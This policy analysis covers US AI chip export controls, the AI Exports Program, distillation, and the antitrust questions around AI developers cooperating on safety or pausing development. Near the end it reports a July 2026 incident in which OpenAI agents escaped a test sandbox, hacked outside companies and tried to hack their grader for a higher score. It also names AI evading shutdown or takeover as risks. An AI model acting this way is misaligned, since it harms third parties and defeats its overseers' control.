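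Japan did not enforce its controls until July, and the Netherlands waited until September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chipmaking equipment. China imported $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

The allies' controls were also weaker. American citizens need a license to give any support to advanced chipmaking in China, but Dutch and Japanese citizens do not. American officials generally refuse licenses for controlled chips, while Japan did not commit to refusing them. The United States had publicly listed Chinese chip and AI companies as restricted buyers, but no ally had done so by early 2025. Taiwan listed Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that June. CSIS found that most allies lack some of the legal powers the United States has, but that willingness and enforcement also matter,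 since the Dutch and Japanese governments had enough power to act when they chose to.

The United States can also pressure allies through a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip, a category that includes practically every chip in the world. South Korean companies came under the rule but might be exempted if their government adopted equivalent controls. CoCom's members, by contrast, agreed on a common list. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that some senators want to go further and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits.

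### Sales to China resume, then stop

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the new policy in January in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). It would review license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default.

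Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), a company may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and it must not divert production from American buyers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that chips entering the country for this test would presumably face a new 25 percent tariff. The government would therefore collect money on each sale it approved, giving it a reason to approve more sales that CoCom's members did not have when they voted on exceptions.

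By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a House committee report described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (ABC News, 2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

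Approval did not always lead to a sale. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter but then stopped shipping them.

Officials meanwhile tried to stop Chinese companies from getting better chips through other countries. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license wherever they operate (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Renting chips was harder to control, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. On November 16 the bureau issued an interim rule on remote access. According to Tang, overseas data centers that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify the end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional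 licensing requirements.

The rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that the affair heightened concern about rented computing in Southeast Asia. Four days after the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older chips were needed.

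Writing for CEPA, another Washington think tank, James Lewis argues that such controls usually backfire. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built its own and became a competitor. American software companies lost ground abroad until the government lifted its encryption controls in 1999, after which they came to dominate the market. Lewis expects chip controls to produce a stronger Chinese chip industry.

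Lewis's best example is encryption, because American companies recovered once the controls ended. Turkey is a weaker example, because it might have wanted its own drones anyway. Lewis accepts that controls can make an opponent's technology more expensive and less capable, which is roughly what the embargo did to the Soviet Union. But he doubts the effect is large enough to justify the damage. This is hard to judge for AI chips because of the gaps in the controls in 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek's early success came partly from hardware it had bought legally.

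### The American AI Exports Program

The second policy is to sell more American AI to countries other than China. A 2025 executive order required the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems so that those countries would not depend on Chinese systems. The department invited proposals from April to June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) contains the rules.

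Each consortium must offer computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for particular uses such as health care. The department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 percent of its value comes from the United States. The models normally need majority-American owners. Foreign companies can join unless they are Chinese, and consortia may not use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In exceptional cases a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only for its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the German think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the models for a package sold in France.

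Government representatives offer foreign buyers a menu of the approved packages. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page also promises faster processing of export licenses and priority access to federal financing, though the rules do not guarantee a license or a loan.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications to its AI export program. A Commerce official said this was three times the expected number and described AI exports as "a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). But former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to GPPi. In November the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). Salesforce is also taking part (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports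 list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The "SI" in the program's new name stands for "Super Intelligence". A second route, for groups formed around a particular deal, was due to open on November 30.

Under the rules, designation "does not confer antitrust immunity" and members remain responsible for obeying competition law. Immunity matters less here than it did for the export associations of 1918, whose members sold the same product and wanted to agree on its price. A chip designer, a cloud company and an application maker mostly sell different things, so they can make a joint offer without dividing a market. The antitrust risk is greater when two model developers or two cloud companies join the same group.

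Critics doubt that companies needed the help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. GPPi adds that the government could then claim those deals as its successes, and that officials who choose consortia without clear criteria could favor friends. The leading American companies sold AI around the world before the program began, so its effect will be as hard to separate from ordinary growth as the effect of the old export associations.

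### Why developers want to act together on distillation

A developer can also lose its lead through distillation, in which a rival sends the developer's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival doesn't need to steal the model, but it usually has to break the developer's terms of use and disguise its accounts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large-scale Chinese distillation efforts in 2026, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

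The problem is partly about safety. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse and block dangerous requests, but it cannot do this for a similar model that a rival has released for anyone to download. Users can also cheaply retrain a downloaded model to answer questions it originally refused.

One developer can close suspicious accounts, but the same people may open accounts with another. Developers could catch more of them by comparing the accounts' network addresses, patterns of use and coded versions of their questions, but they have mostly not done so. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, because of antitrust concerns.

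Meserole also testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller change in cyber abilities, where the gap between closed and downloadable models narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. A Commerce Department analysis cited in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind. These estimates measure different things, and none shows how much of the change came from distillation rather than from Chinese companies' own research. But they suggest the lead is short enough for a few months of delay to matter.

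Stronger action would look more like a cartel. If several American developers have comparable models, a Chinese company needs access to only one of them. One developer could release a new model to trusted customers first, but this would accomplish little unless the others did the same. An agreement among them to do this would limit output, and courts may condemn such an agreement per se.

### What the 2026 bill would allow

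Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, to remove this obstacle. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* defines six "covered" risks:

1. A hostile country, or a company it controls, steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security. The countries are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.
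2. AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer or a government to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four outcomes.
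6. Outsiders gain unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

Companies could exchange information about these risks, or assistance with them, without violating antitrust law. Assistance would include software, data and staff. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first sent the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice describing the specific risk and the restriction.

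In both cases, the companies' "exclusive purpose" must be to reduce the risk, which the bill defines to mean that any other purpose plays no more than an insubstantial part. If sued, the companies would have to prove their purpose and good faith. They would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what they learned from a rival. Because the exemption would only be a defense, a plaintiff could still take them to court, and a cautious lawyer might still advise them not to cooperate.

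Just Security's article, written by people who helped develop the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The argument is convincing for exchanges of information, where the bill expressly excludes price fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of price data from protection. Those exclusions do not apply to agreements to delay, perhaps because the drafters worried that a court would treat an agreed delay as a boycott. A price agreement would very likely fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but it is odd to omit the ban where companies would have the most to gain from a cartel.

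The notice is also much weaker than the 1982 export certificate, which requires advance approval, a public application and annual reports. Under the bill, AI developers could begin a delay as soon as they had given notice. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to a delay. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith. An administration opposed to a slowdown could use this clause to try to block one. Because the first covered risk includes dangerous AI developed by China, the administration could argue that a slowdown would raise the total risk by letting Chinese developers catch up. The companies would then need the judge to give more weight to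 the danger from their own models.

### The cybersecurity law behind it

The bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies had been reluctant to warn competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers saw an antitrust risk. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. Their statement could not stop private or state lawsuits, so Congress passed the act 20 months later. It lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help one another against them, without violating antitrust law.

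Just Security says the 2015 law may not have greatly changed what was legal but did make it much clearer. That is a good precedent for the bill's first exemption. The 2015 law cannot show whether companies would use the second exemption honestly, because an agreement to delay a product takes something away from customers, whereas a company can warn a rival about an attack and keep selling its product.

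### The June 2026 order and Anthropic's withdrawn models

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Officials had earlier considered 90 days, according to reports cited by Just Security. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The government was worried about their abilities, especially in cyberattacks. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to trusted partners, who used it to find weaknesses in their own defenses. Fable was a more restricted model. The controls lasted 18 days, and the models were available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.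 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the resulting system as licensing in practice.

These events show that the government can hold back a finished model within days, without an agreement among developers or an antitrust exemption. If a rule applied to every developer, they also would not have to fear losing customers to each other. The action against Anthropic instead took one company's products off the market while its rivals could keep selling theirs. A developer that expects such treatment may become less willing to tell officials what its models can do.

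Voluntary review has a similar weakness. A developer that wanted to give the government 60 days instead of 30 would lose a month to its competitors. Several developers could agree on 60 days, but they might then face an antitrust suit, one of the problems the July bill is supposed to solve.

### Who gains from the race with China

Companies and officials have used competition with China to argue for opposite policies. In January 2026, Kessler defended selling H200s to China, saying it would strengthen the American technology industry. In May, Anthropic called for stricter export controls to protect the American lead. Leading developers have also asked for a single federal AI standard, saying that conflicting state laws would slow them down.

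Companies' arguments often match their business interests. In July, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese AI models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter about open-weight models. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) points out that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. A ban would remove cheap competitors to the companies that sell closed models, while Nvidia can sell chips to people who run open ones. The pattern is suggestive, but a company's absence from the letter does not prove that it wants a ban.

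In the week that Anthropic asked for tighter controls, it and OpenAI both backed an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from developers, and an OpenAI executive proposed a global system of AI governance that could include China (Axios). Companies that only wanted to use the race to avoid regulation would probably have done neither, although Axios also reports that similar state laws give developers an acceptable national standard.

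The security case rests on more than companies' own claims. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tighter controls, points to evidence that companies in China's military industry got access to advanced computing power, and it criticizes the administration for allowing sales of a chip that parts of that industry had requested. Other evidence comes from governments, including the Pentagon's findings about Alibaba and Tencent and the British estimates of a narrowing gap. This evidence supports chip controls and joint work against distillation fairly well. It gives much less support to looser safety rules at home, because requiring a company to test a model or report on it need not help anyone in China build one.

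### Which arrangements could carry safety information

The bill's first exemption would be the most useful. Suppose a developer finds that a way of phrasing questions gets its model to help with a biological weapon. Its researchers could warn other companies the same day and lend them staff to fix the problem. Small developers outside the Frontier Model Forum could also take part. The bill would not require anyone to share, though, so a company could still keep quiet about an embarrassing failure.

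Under the chip controls, licensing conditions and the new rule on remote access require some sellers of computing power to know who their customers are. A government could build on records of these customers to find out who is training very large models, and so check whether developers were keeping to a limit. The records would not show what a model can do or how carefully its developer tested it, and the remote-access rule covers only data centers that serve particular countries.

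The export program offers the strongest incentives but requires little in return. Consortia must describe how they will protect privacy and secure their systems, and IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* notes that the original order let them propose these measures themselves. The department could require the results of tests for dangerous abilities in return for faster licenses and financing. But the officials reviewing the results would also be promoting the product, and might hesitate to reject an American package if a Chinese one was competing for the same buyer.

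Government testing before release could cover all the leading developers, and officials who found a danger in one company's model could warn the others. The public knows little about how the testing works. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details.

None of these American arrangements was designed to send warnings to Chinese developers, whose mistakes could also hurt people everywhere. Bessent said in May that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. If he is right about the reason, controls that preserve the American lead could help such talks, but they could also give China less reason to trust what it hears.

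## Legal routes for AI developers to cooperate on safety, 2020–2026

The July 2026 bill followed several years of argument about how far AI developers can cooperate on safety under existing law. Most lawyers who have written on the question think that developers can share test results with little risk, but that a court might well find an agreed pause in development illegal. They disagree about whether developers need a new exemption.

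### How the debate began

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues looked for ways developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders could check. One of those colleagues, Haydn Belfield, then studied the legal side with Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer. Their paper *AI & Antitrust* (2021) covers fourteen forms of cooperation, mainly under European Union law, ranging from exchanging information to promising to give away windfall profits from advanced AI. Hua and Belfield concluded that none should raise serious problems if the companies structured it carefully.

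In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, O'Keefe (2021) asked whether American law would allow a professional body to forbid its engineers to build unsafe AI.

Anthropic told a federal agency in 2024 that regulators should explain what safety coordination the law allowed. Felstead built on such requests in 2025 by proposing amending the research law of 1984, passing an exemption modeled on the one for cybersecurity, writing new agency guidelines and encouraging developers to ask for review letters. The legal website Lawfare published two articles on the subject in 2026. The second, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, responded to Anthropic's suggestion of a pause that rivals could verify.

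### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

The table ranks five kinds of cooperation by their likely risk under American law, drawing mainly on Felstead's analysis.

| Conduct | Risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results and accident reports | Low | Including prices, release dates or customer data |
| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | Letting large developers write a standard that shuts out small ones |
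| Joint audits | Low to high | Making one developer's failed test stop another developer's work |
| Agreed delay of a release | High | Leaving the length of the delay open |
| Agreed pause in development | Very high | Stopping all stronger models instead of one dangerous type |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried the legally safest kind of cooperation, with each running its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept them from testing unreleased models. Testing an unreleased model does carry more legal risk, because the tester learns what a competitor is about to sell. The companies may also have been reluctant to show a rival their next product.

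A common standard can limit output too. O'Keefe quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Allied Tube* (1988) that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. But the Court added that safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and are set through a procedure that prevents members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. For this reason, most lower courts apply the rule of reason to private standards.

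Joint audits are harder to classify. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which testers check each model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, and all of them stop work on similar models. They resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Developers could each pause voluntarily, sign a contract with one another to pause, sign separate contracts with the same auditor, or wait for a law that requires a pause. Voluntary pauses involve no agreement, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so neither raises much antitrust risk. A contract among the developers could be illegal per se.

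A shared auditor is an intermediate case. Suppose developers A and B hire the same auditor. If each promises only to stop when its own model fails, this is much like ordinary quality control. If A's failure also obliges B to stop, a court may see the two contracts as one agreement between competitors. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a reasonable argument for being judged under the rule of reason. But the commitments, notices and checks that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

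An agreed delay postpones the release of a finished model, perhaps for 60 days of government testing, while an agreed pause stops development. A short delay for a specific test is easier to justify than an open-ended pause, but this advantage helps only if a court applies the rule of reason.

### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of whom were consulting engineers. Its 1964 ethics rules barred members from giving clients information that would let them compare prices before choosing an engineer. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts but argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public.

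The trial court struck down the ban without deciding whether low bids led to dangerous structures. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that approach in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, admits only arguments about a restraint's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for the restraint. The society argued that competition itself was the danger, which the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In another passage, which O'Keefe quotes, the Court said that exempting products because they might be dangerous would amount to repealing the Act.

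The Court left room for narrower rules. It accepted that ethical norms can promote competition and said the society could ask the trial court to permit a rule aimed at deceptively low bids. Such a rule would help clients choose between engineers, whereas the ban had kept them from comparing prices.

### Does the ruling reach an AI pause?

The ruling very likely covers an agreement among the leading developers to stop building better models for six months. The developers would have to argue that competition pushes them to build dangerous products, which is essentially what the engineers argued. Strong evidence of danger might not help, because the Court rejected the engineers' defense without asking whether it was true.

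Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. The harm from AI could well be on a larger scale, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A judge who took the danger seriously might still find a way around the 1978 ruling, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that when the company risks years of litigation and triple damages.

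A safety standard has better prospects than a general pause. O'Keefe draws three conditions from later cases under which courts may apply the rule of reason to professionals' restraints that would otherwise be illegal per se. A professional body must issue the restraint, and the restraint must not directly affect price or output and must be meant to correct a market failure. In *California Dental* (1999), for example, the Supreme Court ordered a full inquiry into dentists' limits on advertising, partly because patients have trouble judging dental work.

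AI customers have a similar problem, so O'Keefe thinks a professional code against building unsafe AI could plausibly meet the conditions. He claims only that developers would have a respectable argument for the rule of reason, not that they would win. Even this seems optimistic for a broad pause, because halting all stronger models, unlike refusing to build one defective design, would look very much like a limit on output.

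The benefits would also have to go to customers, as O'Keefe acknowledges. A standard that stops a model from leaking its users' data meets this requirement, but a standard meant to prevent a biological attack fits it less well, because most of the people it protects never bought the model. The argument is therefore weakest for the dangers that a pause would mainly address.

### Routes through existing law

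Developers could register a joint venture under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which applies the rule of reason and limits damages. According to Just Security, this will generally not work for AI safety, because researchers need to respond to new dangers quickly and without formal contracts. Felstead also notes that the protection covers people making or performing a contract. Developers could partly solve this by signing one broad contract in advance for testing and warnings. They would still have no protection for a pause, because the law does not protect agreements to limit output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

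A Justice Department review letter suits a planned arrangement, such as a shared auditor, better than an urgent warning, because a reply can take months. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue even if the letter is favorable. Felstead suspects that developers have avoided requesting letters because the Department might decline to state its intentions and leave them more worried. The Department could invite requests, but its recent signals have been mixed. In April 2026 its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies breaking the rules on information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

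The research law has protected standard-setting bodies since 2004. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel thought such a body might handle AI safety without any change in the law. It could define a test for dangerous abilities and publish what counts as a pass. But the research law protects the organization, not the companies that take part in it. Developers who used its meetings to agree on when to release their models would face the same antitrust risk as before.

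Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the President consult industry and approve voluntary agreements among companies "to help provide for the national defense". Companies that follow an approved agreement can cite it as a defense in an antitrust case. Felstead mentions Section 708 only as a subject for future work and does not analyze whether it could cover an AI pause. Joint work to stop foreign agents from stealing models would easily fit the section's purpose. A pause would fit only if the President thought slowing American developers helped national defense, and officials have mostly argued the opposite. Section 708 also requires government approval, whereas the July bill would let developers begin a delay after giving notice.

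Congress could instead pass a new exemption. In 2025 Felstead saw considerable merit in a Law Reform Institute draft that would have protected the exchange of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. The July 2026 bill also covers agreed delays. An exemption could protect developers from private plaintiffs and states as well as federal prosecutors, but it would face strong political suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and, according to Law360, the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging".

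Direct regulation would avoid the problem. If a statute required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, none would need a promise from the others. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. Another member of the Chamber's panel also preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe.

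A compromise would be an industry body that writes rules under federal supervision. Lawfare published a proposal for such a body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Federal supervision would be important because a purely private body that punished members for releasing models would run into antitrust law. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on self-regulation, identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on private bodies of this kind.

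### What the Frontier Model Forum does

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta are now members. The Forum supports outside safety research through a fund. It has also run a voluntary information-sharing arrangement since March 2025, but has published very little about how it works.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to distill their models. The Forum's director testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation, which suggests that they were sharing information to detect it but not planning a joint response.

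The Forum's work shows that rivals can exchange some sensitive information without waiting for an exemption. But its members do not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, or any startups, so a warning shared among members may not reach another developer with the same problem. None of the Forum's known activities limits what its members build.

### Promises to slow down if others do

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

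Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Keeping the promise in OpenAI's charter to do both could therefore create an illegal agreement. Such an agreement may never arise, because the charter does not say which projects would qualify or how OpenAI would judge their chances of success.

Anthropic made a more direct promise in a 2026 essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. It expected to slow down or pause if good ways to verify compliance existed and the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow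 AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Conditional promises are easy to make, because a company can keep one forever by waiting for its rivals to move. They are still more useful than general appeals. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risks, collected tens of thousands of signatures for a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused. When a company names its conditions, others can try to meet them, and critics can cite the promise if they are met and the company doesn't act.

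The promises also carry a legal risk, because one company's offer to pause if others do can look like part of an agreement when a rival publicly says it would do the same. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September over an alleged agreement to slow AI, relying on the companies' public statements. A company that only watches its rivals and adjusts its own plans is safer, since courts do not treat such tacit coordination as an agreement.

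### Cooperation under EU law

An American exemption would not protect developers from EU competition law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU. Hua and Belfield note that fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover and that private claims can far exceed the fine.

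Article 101(3) exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Joint safety research could meet these conditions fairly easily. In its 2023 rules on joint research, the EU says such research is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

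A pause would be harder to defend under competition law. Developers could argue that safer AI is a form of technical progress, though American courts may refuse to consider that argument. But a pause works best if every leading developer joins, which would also leave the least competition.

Direct regulation has gone further in Europe than in the United States. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Developers therefore do not need a private agreement to hold one another to those minimum standards, but they would need one for any pause the Act did not require.

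### The 2026 American consultation

The Justice Department and the FTC held a consultation in February 2026 on replacing the guidelines they had withdrawn. They asked which technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave information and data sharing as one example. Andrew Ferguson had voted against the withdrawal before he became FTC chairman, which suggests some support for new guidelines.

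Restoring the old text unchanged would not help the largest AI developers much. Its "safety zones" covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, and joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that leading developers working together would meet either test.

Several groups asked for something more specific. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, asked for clearer treatment of common standards, safety testing and research ventures. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, proposed safe harbors in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) for information that companies had aggregated, anonymized or withheld until it was out of date. These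 would suit yearly accident statistics but not an urgent warning about one company's model, which would have to be specific and current.

New guidelines would probably help most with testing and information-sharing, where company lawyers mainly need reassurance. They could also explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, as Felstead suggests. But they could not overturn the engineers' case or bind a private plaintiff.

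### Is the legal fear overstated?

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing routes that differ in protection and oversight. Felstead, who wants new protections, agrees that most safety cooperation short of a pause might well survive in court. Antitrust investigations are also expensive, so the agencies have to choose their cases.

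Supporters of an exemption reply that uncertainty alone can stop cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also commented in the consultation, cites the limited scope of the 2025 tests as an example. This evidence is fairly weak, because the employees spoke off the record and a company would rather blame antitrust law than admit that it doesn't want to help a competitor. The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the exemption proposal, accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

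Felstead's 2025 paper found no sign that any AI developer had asked the Justice Department for a review letter, which developers should have been eager to do if legal fear were the main obstacle to cooperation. Reviews often take months, as Just Security points out, and companies may dislike showing their plans to a possible prosecutor. Still, the apparent lack of requests makes it harder to believe that legal uncertainty is all that holds developers back.

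The fear of antitrust action seems exaggerated for sharing test results and warnings, but well founded for an agreed pause. Even a government that leaves AI companies alone might object to a pause, because it would stop them from competing to overtake one another. According to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, the White House economic official Ryan Baasch said in March 2026 that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI because at least five frontier labs were competing and kept "leapfrogging" one another, which he called a blessing.

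## The call to slow AI development and the antitrust waiver, September to December 2026

By mid-September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed a call to slow the competition that Baasch had praised in March. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, usually called the waiver, to let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request, and four consumers sued over an alleged pact. By early December some companies had delayed their own work, but they had not announced any joint slowdown.

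### The July incident and the employees' letter

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training for two weeks and tightened its security, according to Kahn (2026). OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said afterward that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for what new models can do.

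A week later, on July 28, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. Signatories came from most of the best-known developers and from smaller ones such as Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the count passed 1,200 the next day.

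The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a similarly cautious statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI, and it offered to help with government-led work.

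Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argues that companies and governments must prepare for such cooperation, or they may be unable to coordinate when they need to. This is a good argument for research on how to check what a rival is training.

Asking the government for help carried little legal risk. In *Noerr* (1961), a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for a restriction, even one that would reduce competition.

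### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

The second was the OpenAI incident, in which the agents worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

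The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents during a test, but much weaker evidence about when a disaster might follow. Amodei presented the 6-to-12-month timeframe as a worry rather than a finding.

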